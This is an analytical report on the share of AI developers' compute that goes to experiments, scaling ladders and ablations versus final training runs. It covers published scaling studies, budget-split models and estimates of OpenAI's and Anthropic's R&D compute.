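A developer can skip some experiments if someone else has already published the results. Two large studies of this kind came mainly from StepFun, a Chinese AI company.

The first produced a formula called Step Law for choosing the learning rate and batch size. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale: Part I*, trained 3,700 models, which took nearly a million GPU-hours. For a model with N parameters (leaving out those that represent the vocabulary) and D training tokens, they found:

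best learning rate ≈ 1.79 × N^−0.713 × D^0.307

best batch size in tokens ≈ 0.58 × D^0.571

Researchers tested a formula for choosing learning rate and batch size by training 120 models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, using a different combination of the two settings for each model. The formula's choice gave a loss 0.09% above the lowest of the 120, compared with 0.4% to 1% for four earlier formulas.

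These small differences matter because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Under Kaplan and colleagues' power law, making up for a loss that is 0.09% too high takes about 2% more compute, and making up for one that is 0.4% to 1% too high takes about 8% to 20% more. On a flagship run, the better formula could therefore save more compute than many developers use on their entire ladders.

It is uncertain whether the Step Law formula works at the scale of Llama 3, which used about 60,000 times as much compute as the 1-billion-parameter test models. The formula held up reasonably well for mixtures of experts and for data with much more code or with Chinese text added, but a developer would still want to check it on some larger runs of its own.

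The second study, *Predictable Scale: Part II* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), produced Farseer, a formula for predicting a model's loss from its size and training data. The researchers trained about 1,000 models over roughly 3 million GPU-hours, slightly more than DeepSeek used for the final run of V3. They then predicted the loss of a model with 25.1 billion parameters, far larger than any they had used to fit the formula, and were off by 0.47%.

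Farseer also shows how much predictions improve when the experiments are larger. When the fit included only models with up to 1.9 billion parameters, the prediction for a model with 6.4 billion was off by 0.60%. By the same conversion as before, that error corresponds to about 12% of compute, which is more than many individual improvements save. Including models with up to 5.4 billion parameters cut the error to 0.06%. A model of that size takes less than three times as much compute as one with 1.9 billion parameters trained on the same amount of data, so the tenfold gain in accuracy could be worth the extra compute.

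Both teams promised to release their results and models. *Practical Scaling Laws* has already reused 404 of the Farseer runs to test a different formula. Magnusson and colleagues also released their models, after using about 820,000 GPU-hours, three times as many as SmolLM3's main run used.

A shared formula lowers the overhead of a developer that uses it. The 3 million GPU-hours behind Farseer count toward StepFun's R&D compute, but not toward the overhead of another developer's model.

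### Improvements that grow with scale

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a case in which proxy runs with 1,000 times less compute accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model. But it argues that developers must run some larger experiments to find out whether a particular kind of prediction from small runs can be trusted.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest examples of small runs misjudging an improvement. It compares the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to 2023 budgets of about 10²² FLOP, the paper estimates that moving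 from LSTMs to early Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352.

A small experiment would have picked the right design here but greatly underestimated its value, which matters if switching designs takes a lot of engineering work. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some methods make small models worse and large ones better. A developer that tested only small models would reject such a method and might never discover the mistake.

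The Transformer may be an exception in that its benefit grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested several other changes, including new optimisers and ways of keeping signals in a stable range, and most saved less than half the compute. A Transformer with four newer components improved with scale at almost the same rate as one without them. A small ablation should estimate the benefit of changes like these about correctly. But by their estimate, 88% of the progress they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from two changes whose benefits grew with scale: the Transformer and the better balance of model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues found.

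These estimates are rough because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning Transformers than LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

Separate ablations can also overstate the combined gain, because improvements can overlap. Multiplying the gains Gundlach and colleagues measured one at a time gives a 21.7-fold reduction in compute, but all the changes together reduced it only 7.9-fold. A developer that approves ten changes from ten small tests still needs to train a model with all of them, as Reflection did for Beam.

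### Test runs before GPT-4.5

Some experiments have to be large because they test the computing system as well as the model. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4.5 with exactly the same systems as GPT-4. The new run was so large that OpenAI had to spread it over several clusters of chips. *Training and Deploying GPT-4.5*, a summary of a discussion among OpenAI staff by the software company ZenML, reports that the team did multiple large test runs before the final one.

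OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute these runs used. They could have used many chips without using much compute, because testing whether the clusters work together may require most of the chips for only a short time. If the final run lasted 122 days, the middle estimate given earlier, a run on all of its chips for a week would have used 6% as much compute and cost about $22 million. A run on a tenth of the chips for a month would have used about 2.5% as much compute as the final run.

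A short test can miss faults that take time to appear. Hugging Face was about a tenth of the way through training SmolLM3 when it found the bug that forced a restart. Finding such a fault in advance would take a rehearsal about that long, on a similar arrangement of chips. For a run the size of GPT-4.5, a rehearsal of that length would occupy all the chips for 12 days and cost about $39 million.

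### A sample budget

Suppose a developer runs 100 ablations that each use 0.1% of the final run's compute, 10 larger tests at 1% each and one rehearsal at 10%. The last column of the table shows how large each experiment would be if the final run were Llama 3 and the developer shrank the model and its training data by the same factor.

| Experiments | Compute for each | Total compute | Size of each for Llama 3 |
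|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ablations | 0.1% | 10% | 13 billion parameters, 490 billion tokens |
| 10 larger tests | 1% | 10% | 41 billion parameters, 1.6 trillion tokens |
| 1 rehearsal | 10% | 10% | 128 billion parameters, 4.9 trillion tokens |
| All | | 30% | |

The experiments would add 30% to the final run's compute and make up 23% of the total. SmolLM3's ablations alone took 42% as much compute as its main run, so 30% is not excessive for a small model. For Llama 3, however, the rehearsal would use more compute than DeepSeek-V3's entire pre-training run.

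The ablations are the easiest part to shrink. At 0.1% of Llama 3's compute, each one would be about 20 times as large as Meta's dataset tests and 50 times as large as the biggest runs in *DataDecide*. If the developer cut each one to 0.01%, the overhead would fall from 30% to 21%. Or it could run 1,000 of these smaller ablations with the compute it had planned for 100.

Saving compute on the larger runs is riskier because they are meant to catch problems that the small ones miss. If the rehearsal reveals a serious fault and the developer has to repeat the whole rehearsal, the overhead rises from 30% to 40%. The budget also excludes post-training experiments and failures during the final run.

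## How the share should change as target runs grow

If a developer sizes its experiments as fixed percentages of the final run, a final run a thousand times larger needs a thousand times as much experimental compute. Whether that is sensible depends on what the experiments are for. Simple algebra can only illustrate how much the appropriate share might vary, and no company has published the records needed to test the results.

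### How much compute a ladder needs

A ladder's overhead depends on three numbers: the number of runs at each compute budget (k), the factor between one budget and the next (g), and the largest run's compute as a fraction of the final run's (s). The runs at the top budget together take k × s times the final run's compute. Those one budget down take 1/g as much, those below them 1/g² as much, and so on. Adding these up gives

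ladder overhead ≈ k × s × (1 + 1/g + 1/g² + …) = k × s × g/(g − 1)

Suppose a ladder has 6 runs per budget, budgets 3.16 times apart (two steps per factor of ten), and a largest run that uses a thousandth of the final run's compute. The overhead is then 0.9%. Llama 3's ladder had about 13 runs per budget, budgets about 3 times apart near the top, and a largest run that used 1/3,800 of the final run's compute. For Llama 3, the formula gives an overhead of about 0.5%, which matches the result of adding up the budgets one by one.

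The formula assumes the same number of runs at every budget and a ladder that continues downwards indefinitely, but with this spacing, stopping after five budgets changes the result by less than 1%. Spacing budgets 3.16 times apart instead of 10 doubles the number of steps but adds only about a third to the compute. The size of the largest run matters far more than the spacing, because developers' choices differ so widely. Relative to its final run, Beam's largest ladder run was about 250 times the size of Llama 3's.

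### Three policies for a growing flagship

Suppose a developer starts with this 0.9% ladder for a final run of 10²⁴ FLOP, and its final runs then grow a thousandfold. The overhead depends on what happens to the largest experiment:

| Final run (FLOP) | Largest experiment stays at 10²¹ FLOP | Extrapolation factor stays at 1,000 | Extrapolation factor falls from 1,000 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
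| 10²⁵ | 0.09% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| 10²⁶ | 0.009% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| 10²⁷ | 0.0009% | 0.9% | 8.8% |

Keeping the largest experiment the same size makes sense if small models remain informative about target runs of any size, as they roughly do for learning rates under Yang and colleagues' rules. A fixed extrapolation factor makes sense if a forecast's error depends on how far the developer extrapolates. The factor would have to fall if larger runs had new problems that only large experiments could reveal, or if more of the available improvements depended on scale.

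Even at a constant percentage of the final run's compute, experiments can become very large. For a final run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the 0.9% ladder uses 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost a quarter of the compute for Llama 3's final run. The 8.8% ladder uses more than twice as much as that run.

In all three policies, the largest experiment grows as the final run's compute to the power p, so the overhead grows as that compute to the power p − 1. The three columns have p = 0, p = 1 and p = 4/3. Between Chinchilla and Llama 3, the final run grew 65-fold and the largest ladder run only 3.3-fold, so p was about 0.3. But two ladders from different companies are weak evidence of a trend, and Beam's extrapolation factor of 15 doesn't fit this pattern at all.

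### The best split of a fixed budget

Developers use a scaling ladder to answer a set question, such as how large the model should be. Ablations are more open-ended, because a developer can always test another idea. Each success is also worth more on a larger run. An improvement that cuts compute by 1% saves 10²² FLOP on a 10²⁴ FLOP run and 10²⁵ FLOP on a 10²⁷ FLOP run.

Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of compute to divide between experiments (E) and one final run (F). The experiments make the final run more efficient, so that it performs like a larger one:

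effective compute = constant × F × E^λ

The exponent λ measures how much experiments help. Doubling them multiplies efficiency by 2^λ, which is a 37% gain if λ is 0.45.

At the best split, an extra FLOP raises effective compute by the same amount whether it goes to the final run or to experiments. Making the final run 1% larger takes F/100 and raises effective compute by 1%. Running 1% more experiments takes E/100 and raises effective compute by λ%. The returns per FLOP are equal when 1/F = λ/E, or E = λF. The best development overhead, E/F, is therefore λ, and experiments should take λ/(1 + λ) of the total, whatever the budget.

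| λ | Effect of doubling experiments on efficiency | Best overhead | Final run as part of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +7% | 10% | 91% |
| 0.45 | +37% | 45% | 69% |
| 1 | +100% | 100% | 50% |
| 4.6 | 24 times as high | 460% | 18% |
| 9 | 512 times as high | 900% | 10% |

A final-run share of 10%, close to the estimate for OpenAI in 2024, would need λ = 9. Doing 10% more experiments would then make training more than twice as efficient, which isn't plausible. If OpenAI was dividing its compute sensibly, much of the compute outside final runs must have had some purpose other than improving that year's final runs.

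This derivation assumes that λ is the same at every scale, that the company always has enough researchers and ideas to use the compute, and that experiments cost the same per FLOP as final runs. If the best ideas come first, λ falls as experiments increase, and a richer company should spend a smaller share on them.

Developers can also miss the best split moderately and lose fairly little effective compute. With λ = 0.45, experiments should take 31% of the budget. A developer that gives them 50% gets only 10% less effective compute than the best possible, and one that gives them 10% gets 22% less. Giving them 90% loses more than three quarters of the effective compute. Moderate differences between sensible companies are therefore weak evidence of whose judgement was better.

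### When improvements last

A low share of compute for the final run is easier to explain if improvements carry over to later models. Suppose a company trains one flagship a year and values the same percentage improvement equally in each. Each year's experiments multiply efficiency by E^λ, and that gain lasts for n flagships, on top of gains from other years.

Now 1% more compute for experiments this year improves n flagships by λ% each, while a 1% larger final run improves only one. The best overhead becomes nλ, so experiments should take nλ/(1 + nλ) of the year's compute. With λ = 0.45 and n = 10, experiments take 82% and the final run takes 18%. Olmo 3's final runs happened to take 18% too.

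Reusing experiments for later flagships justifies a larger experiment share only if those flagships come out of later budgets. If a company trains ten models from one year's budget, all ten benefit from the experiments, but the same budget must also cover ten final runs, and the best share goes back to λ/(1 + λ). Releasing many models a year therefore doesn't justify a larger share. Ten annual flagships would take a decade, and most parts of a training recipe probably don't last that long.

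Growth can have the same effect over a shorter time. Suppose the company values an improvement by the FLOP it saves, and its final runs grow fourfold a year. An improvement that lasts for three flagships then counts as much as 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 uses on the first. With λ = 0.45, the best final-run share is 9.6%. This matches Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, but only by chance, since an improvement that lasted for two flagships would give 31%. The direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact percentage. The faster a company expects its runs to grow, the larger the share of compute it should spend on experiments now.

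### Must experiments grow with the frontier?

The split above assumes that a given experiment improves a large run by the same percentage as a small one. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examine what happens if this assumption is wrong. They mainly ask whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress dramatically without more compute. The answer depends largely on whether extra researchers, human or AI, can make up for a shortage of experiments.

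They compare two versions of the same economic model. In the first, research depends on labour and the total amount of research compute. In the second, it depends on labour and the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

number of experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

Here x is how many times smaller than the frontier run an experiment can be and still give results that extrapolate to it. If a thousandth of the frontier run's size is enough, x is 1,000. A company whose research compute is three times its training compute could then run 3,000 such experiments. If its frontier run grew tenfold while its research compute grew threefold, it could run only 900. Better algorithms wouldn't raise that number, because they make research and training compute more effective in the same proportion.

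In the second version, efficiency depends on the ratio of experiment compute (E) to final-run compute (F), so a company that lets the ratio fall learns more slowly. If efficiency depends on (E/F)^λ instead of E^λ, experiments should take λ of the total instead of λ/(1 + λ), or 45% instead of 31% when λ is 0.45. The best share is still the same for every budget.

Whitfill and Wu tested which version fits using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, σ, from how research compute per employee changed as pay rose relative to the price of compute. If σ is above 1, a company can fairly easily use more of one input in place of the other. If σ is below 1, it needs both together, and at 0, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

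The first version gave σ = 2.58. The second gave −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same history produces both results because compute became much cheaper relative to staff while frontier runs became much larger. Companies bought far more compute per employee, which looks like substitution. But the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than the cost of an employee, and companies paid for the experiments anyway, which makes it look as if neither can replace the other.

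Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, which is a serious gap for the question of how the share changes. They assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report of OpenAI's spending in 2024. If that ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the error would not affect σ. But if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second "could be badly wrong" because it holds the number of frontier experiments constant.

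The assumption also makes the second estimate partly circular. Because a third of training compute is used as a proxy for research compute, the equation relates only headcount, pay, compute prices and training compute, and contains no independent information about experiments. The first estimate is sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. A different method lowered σ to 0.89, which would make labour and compute mild complements.

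Other economic work has not settled the matter. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives compute a weight of about two thirds in research, so doubling compute would speed up progress by almost 60%. The post proposes giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets, which would come close to measuring λ directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experimental compute as a possible bottleneck, alongside human labour, data, training compute and the compute that runs AI researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves to future research how a company should divide compute among these uses.

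### What sped up Anthropic?

The role of experimental compute became a subject of dispute in November 2026, after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its assessment of research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

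The doubling is uncertain. METR's main estimate was a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. Adding recent unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

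METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that this leaves out the compute used for experiments. If AI lets researchers produce and code more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

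speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. If the price of compute and the value of progress stay the same, the company should also use K times as much R&D compute, because the value of an extra chip depends on the amount of labour per chip. Progress then speeds up K times, with 55% of the speedup (on a logarithmic scale) coming from labour and 45% from compute. Splitting METR's 80% in these proportions attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute, leaving 20% for other causes.

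To double the speed of progress, AI would have to make researchers 3.5 times as productive if compute stayed fixed, but only twice as productive if compute grew in step. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers an even larger effect that Anthropic's comments on its Mythos model suggested, and judges it very unlikely.

Tadepalli recognises that the price of compute may not be constant. To expand R&D compute, Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them from training and serving customers, and it gives up more as it takes more. But for labour to account for 80% of the joint effect of labour and compute, the cost of an additional chip would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of R&D compute. Slow reallocation could also give labour that share, but only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year.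 Tadepalli finds this hard to believe because dividing up compute is a central decision for the company.

Some of the disagreement is about how much of a gain to credit to AI and how much to extra chips. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had given its researchers more to test, one could reasonably credit AI with the whole gain. Separating the two matters for policy, because a limit on R&D compute would slow progress more if the extra chips were necessary. It also matters for the final run's share of compute, which would fall as a company added chips for experiments.

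Anthropic's accounts suggest that the increase may have been smaller than the formula implies. Anthropic's compute was already growing rapidly before October 2025, so compute growth can explain the acceleration only if that growth sped up. According to Josh You, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and spending then grew about fourfold a year to an estimated $6.8 billion in 2025. On that trend, it would have reached about $30 billion to $32 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, but it reached $39 billion.

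That is a quarter to a third above the trend, whereas Tadepalli's argument, with K = 2, would require R&D compute to be double the trend. In Greenblatt's formula, a quarter to a third more compute speeds up progress by only 10% to 14%. This check is rough because it uses total spending. If Anthropic moved chips from customers to research, its R&D compute rose more than this, and if it paid higher prices, all its compute rose less. METR saw internal figures on training compute that might settle the question, but most of its key evidence remains redacted.

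Interviews with staff support the view that experiments are a constraint. Tadepalli cites one Anthropic researcher who felt limited by ideas and compute but no longer by code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise reports that its researchers are contributing code faster and running more experiments. METR, however, found no major bottleneck in experimental compute for the following twelve months. These findings can be consistent if the companies keep adding chips.

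Faster research should raise the share of compute that goes to experiments. Greenblatt's exponent, which describes the speed of progress, is connected to λ, which describes how efficient training ends up. If efficiency would otherwise triple in a year, 1% more R&D compute makes it about 0.5% higher at the end of that year, so λ is about 0.5. If AI doubles the speed of progress, λ doubles to about 1. For a single model, the best share for experiments then rises from 33% to 50%. This calculation assumes that Greenblatt's formula is right and leaves out the chips that run the AI researchers.

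Those chips may soon be a large expense too. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson values researchers' use of coding agents at the prices customers pay. If that use kept doubling every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the trend can't last long. But even a few more doublings could noticeably reduce the share left for final runs.

### What has happened to final runs

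In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI judges that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier the same year. But OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute in total to develop than GPT-4.5.

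The reason was a change in post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New techniques for reasoning models then made post-training so useful that developers could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match one with $200 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

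OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that this would have needed more experiments than OpenAI had the time or compute for, since each test takes longer on a larger model and competition was pressing it to release something soon. If so, a shortage of compute for experiments limited the size of the final run. A developer in that position may do best to train a smaller flagship model and spend more compute on learning how to train it, at least until the new methods mature.

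If OpenAI had spent $480 million on final runs in 2025, as it did in 2024, the final-run share would have fallen from 9.6% to 5.3%. To keep the share at 9.6%, OpenAI would have had to spend about $860 million on final runs. Nobody has published an estimate of how much it actually spent on them.

GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider slowdown in the growth of training compute. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, which means growth of less than 1.6-fold a year. Companies kept building data centres, so they had more compute relative to the size of their training runs. Epoch AI expected the slowdown to be temporary, because post-training would soon be a large enough part of the total that tripling it would roughly triple the whole run. Epoch AI also thought GPT-6 would probably use more training compute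 than GPT-4.5.

Over a longer period, the compute used in final runs and the dollars companies spend on compute have grown at similar rates, though the two aren't directly comparable because faster chips provide more FLOP per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier models, measured in FLOP, grew about 4.2-fold a year. Compute spending has recently grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

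According to Epoch AI's breakdown, developers each year used about 1.7 times as many chips as the year before, ran them for about 1.5 times as long, and used chips that were about 1.4 times as fast. If the price of a chip-hour had stayed the same, the cost of a final run would have grown about 2.6-fold a year. The cost of a company's largest run would then have fallen relative to its total spending, by about 14% a year if that spending tripled annually and by about 35% a year if it quadrupled.

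That is weak evidence that the final-run share is falling. Newer chips usually cost more per hour, which would make final runs more expensive than calculated here. The trends also cover different years and different groups of models, and company spending includes the cost of serving customers. The share could therefore have been falling quickly or hardly changing.

No public series shows a company's final-run share over time. The estimates for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai each cover a single year, and Anthropic's measurements cover a single week and don't separate final runs. Ai2's two accounts of its Olmo models come closest. Development rises from 33% of energy use in the first to 81% in the second, but the accounts cover different models, and only the second includes post-training in full. Whitfill and Wu have data spanning a decade, but they assume the final-run share instead of measuring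 it.

Larsen and Dean suggest that companies log every job's GPU-hours, along with details such as the type of work and the model involved. A company with such a log could easily compile the series by adding up the entries for the runs that produced its released models and calculating the share for any period.

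## Estimating total research compute from known training runs

Outsiders can often estimate how much compute a released model took to train, but they rarely know anything about the experiments behind it. To estimate the total, they usually multiply the final run's compute by a factor that accounts for everything else. A factor of 2 means everything else took as much compute as the final run. The factor is 1 plus the overhead, which is all other compute divided by the final run's compute. Dividing 1 by the factor gives the final run's share of the total.

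### The standard factor

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates total development compute by multiplying the compute of the final training run by a factor of 1.2 to 4, with a median of 2.2. The factor is meant to cover experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. For GPT-4, it raises the estimated hardware cost from about $40 million for the final run to about $90 million for all of development.

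The first four rows of this table are the evidence for the factor. The last three rows show the factors implied by the final-run shares that Denain and Wu estimated from company accounts.

| Evidence | Factor | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | at least 1.14 | the final run and smaller versions of the model |
| Meta's AI infrastructure | 1.5 | all experimentation and training |
| OPT-175B | about 2 | ablations, baselines and downtime |
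| BLOOM | 2.7 | all the project's model training and related work |
| MiniMax | 4.4 | a year of R&D spending |
| Z.ai | 8.1 | a year of R&D spending |
| OpenAI | 10.4 | a year of R&D spending |

Cottier and colleagues gave little weight to the GPT-3 figure because it leaves out failures and most experiments. Meta's figure is probably also low, since it counts some tuning and retraining as training. The researchers set the top of their range at 4 because they judged that a developer might need several large experiments before the final run, though no project in their evidence had a factor that high.

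The two sets of factors differ greatly. OpenAI's final runs cost an estimated $480 million in 2024. Multiplying that by 2.2 gives about $1.1 billion of R&D compute, and multiplying by 4 gives $1.9 billion, but OpenAI spent about $5 billion. If the distribution that Cottier and colleagues used described whole companies, there would be about a 3% chance of a factor above MiniMax's and a 1 in 100,000 chance of one above OpenAI's.

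Cottier and colleagues meant their factor to cover the compute used to develop one model, while a company's accounts cover all its research. OpenAI could therefore have had a factor of 2.2 for each model it released and still have spent most of its R&D budget on other work.

Model development may also have changed. All the evidence for the standard factor comes from models trained by 2022, before developers used much compute to teach models to reason. Olmo 3, from 2025, has a factor of 5.6 counting only its own development, well above the top of the standard range. SmolLM3's factor is only 1.6, but that excludes post-training.

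### Dollars, chip-hours and FLOP

The three company factors are ratios of spending. To turn them into ratios of FLOP, you need to know how efficiently research jobs use chips compared with final runs. If M is the factor for spending and u is the utilisation of research jobs divided by that of final runs, then

factor for FLOP = 1 + u × (M − 1)

This assumes that both kinds of work pay the same price for a chip-hour.

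| Company | Factor for spending | FLOP, u = 0.75 | FLOP, u = 0.5 | FLOP, u = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10.4 | 8.1 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| Z.ai | 8.1 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| MiniMax | 4.4 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

MiniMax falls inside the standard range if its research jobs ran at half the utilisation of its final runs. OpenAI does so only if the ratio was less than a third. Nobody has published u for any of these companies. Hugging Face's small tests ran at least as fast per chip as its main run, so u could be near 1 for well-organised ablations, but not for chips that sit idle while researchers debug.

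This correction for idle time is appropriate when comparing research compute with a threshold in FLOP, but not when estimating how many chips a company uses for research.

Mixing pricing methods can cause a similar error. Cottier and colleagues calculated training costs from both hardware depreciation and cloud rental prices, and the rental prices gave costs about twice as high on average. Dividing a company's cloud bill by a final-run cost based on depreciation would therefore roughly double the factor.

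### Matching the spending to the models

The factor also depends on which months of spending an analyst matches to which models. If spending triples every year, it grows by 32% a quarter, so moving the spending window by one quarter while keeping the same models would change OpenAI's factor from 10.4 to 7.9 or 13.7. If spending quadruples every year, the same shift would cause an error of up to 41%.

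A longer delay between experiments and final runs could explain much of the gap between the two kinds of factor. If the experiments behind OpenAI's 2024 final runs took place a year earlier, when the rest of its R&D budget was a third as large, that other R&D would come to about $1.5 billion. Adding $480 million for the final runs gives a factor of 4.1. The company would still have spent $5 billion in 2024, but much of that would have gone toward later models. Both factors could therefore be right, with 10.4 reflecting what the company spent in a year and 4.1 reflecting what it took to produce that year's models.

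The factor also has to cover the same models as the training cost it multiplies. OpenAI's factor of 10.4 is relative to all its released models. It would be 12.8 relative to GPT-4.5 alone, which cost about $390 million. Multiplying GPT-4.5's cost by 10.4 would therefore give $4.1 billion, which is almost a fifth too low. MiniMax's R&D spending was 4.4 times the cost of all its final runs but 7.8 times the estimated cost of its largest, the video model Hailuo 02.

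Denain and Wu count a base model's training only once if the company also released a fine-tuned version. They leave out models that companies sold directly to customers but never released publicly. They expect this omission to matter little, because companies probably built those models by adding a small amount of training to ones they had released.

Experiments that serve several models create the opposite problem. Suppose a developer trains two flagships with 100 units of compute each, and 120 units of experiments inform both. If you count all the experiments toward each model, both have a factor of 2.2, and the total appears to be 440 units instead of 320. If ten such models shared the same experiments, you would get 2,200 units instead of 1,120. Adding up separate estimates for every model in a family can therefore exaggerate a company's research compute, even if the estimate for each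 model is reasonable.

### Starting from the chips

The opposite approach is to estimate a company's total computing power and subtract what it uses to serve customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) does this most thoroughly for OpenAI, which has disclosed the electrical power of its computing fleet: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024, and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025.

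To convert power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation. It then divides the power by what each kind of chip draws, including its share of the power for servers and networking. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts. A newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.5 H100s, based on peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. If OpenAI had only H100s, 1.9 gigawatts would power 1.3 million of them. If it had only GB200s, the same power would run the equivalent of 2.3 million H100s.

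Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's total compute at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives a similar figure of 1.64 million. About half of that spending, or $8 billion, went to R&D, so Epoch AI attributes about 900,000 H100-equivalents to R&D.

OpenAI's fleet more than quadrupled during the year, so the year-end figure is well above the average. If growth was steady, OpenAI had about 900,000 H100-equivalents in an average month, about 450,000 of them for R&D. Multiplying the year-end figure by the hours in a year would overstate R&D compute by roughly a factor of two.

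The total and the inference subtracted from it also have to cover the same chips. OpenAI's figures probably exclude the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models, which Epoch AI thinks could amount to up to about 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. Subtracting this inference from a total that excludes it would cut the R&D estimate by up to half. The chip-based method isn't fully independent of company accounts, because it uses spending to split compute between R&D and inference. It also doesn't measure utilisation, so it counts idle chips as used.

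The method is weaker for other companies. For Anthropic, the main evidence is a memo to investors in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three quarters of OpenAI's power, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI must first guess what fraction of Google's chips the lab uses, and its interval is 32% to 67%. Meta's AI lab could have between a third and four fifths of Meta's chips, with most of the rest used to recommend posts and advertisements.

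### OpenAI both ways

The methods are easiest to compare for OpenAI in 2024, because Epoch AI has estimated both OpenAI's fleet and its final training runs. At the middle estimates, GPT-4.5 took 185 million H100-hours, and all the released models together took about 230 million.

Research compute can also be estimated from the size of OpenAI's fleet, which Epoch AI puts at 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 at the end of 2024. If the fleet grew at a constant rate, it averaged about 214,000 over the year, enough to provide 1.9 billion H100-hours. R&D accounted for 74% of OpenAI's compute spending, which implies about 1.4 billion H100-hours for R&D. Epoch AI's interval for the fleet's size gives a range of 1.0 billion to 1.7 billion.

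| Method | OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 (H100-hours) |
|---|---|
| Final runs × 1.2 to 4 (standard factor) | 0.3–0.9 billion |
| Final runs × 4.4 to 8.1 (MiniMax and Z.ai) | 1.0–1.9 billion |
| Chips minus inference | 1.0–1.7 billion |
| $5 billion ÷ $2.12 per hour | 2.4 billion |

A reasonable range is 1.0 billion to 2.4 billion. Even the upper end of the standard factor gives less than this, unless GPT-4.5 took much more compute than the middle estimate, which is possible.

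The last row is high because it assumes that all of OpenAI's R&D compute was as cheap as GPT-4.5's is assumed to have been. Dividing OpenAI's total spending of $6.8 billion by its 1.9 billion H100-hours gives an average price of about $3.60 per H100-hour. OpenAI may have been paying for older chips that delivered less computing power per dollar, and its bills may have included more than chips. Alternatively, the fleet may have been larger than the estimate based on power figures. Epoch AI's estimate based on spending is 506,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, about a third more. The average price for 2025, calculated the same way, is about $2.07, so the high price seems to be specific to 2024.

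If the chip-based estimate is right, OpenAI's factor was about 6 in chip-hours, not 10.4, and final runs took about 17% of R&D chip-time. If research also ran at half the utilisation of final runs, the factor in FLOP would be only 3.5, which is within the standard range. So prices and lower utilisation in research might explain a large part of the apparent conflict between OpenAI's accounts and Cottier et al. This is far from certain, because it relies on a guess about utilisation and an unexplained difference in price.

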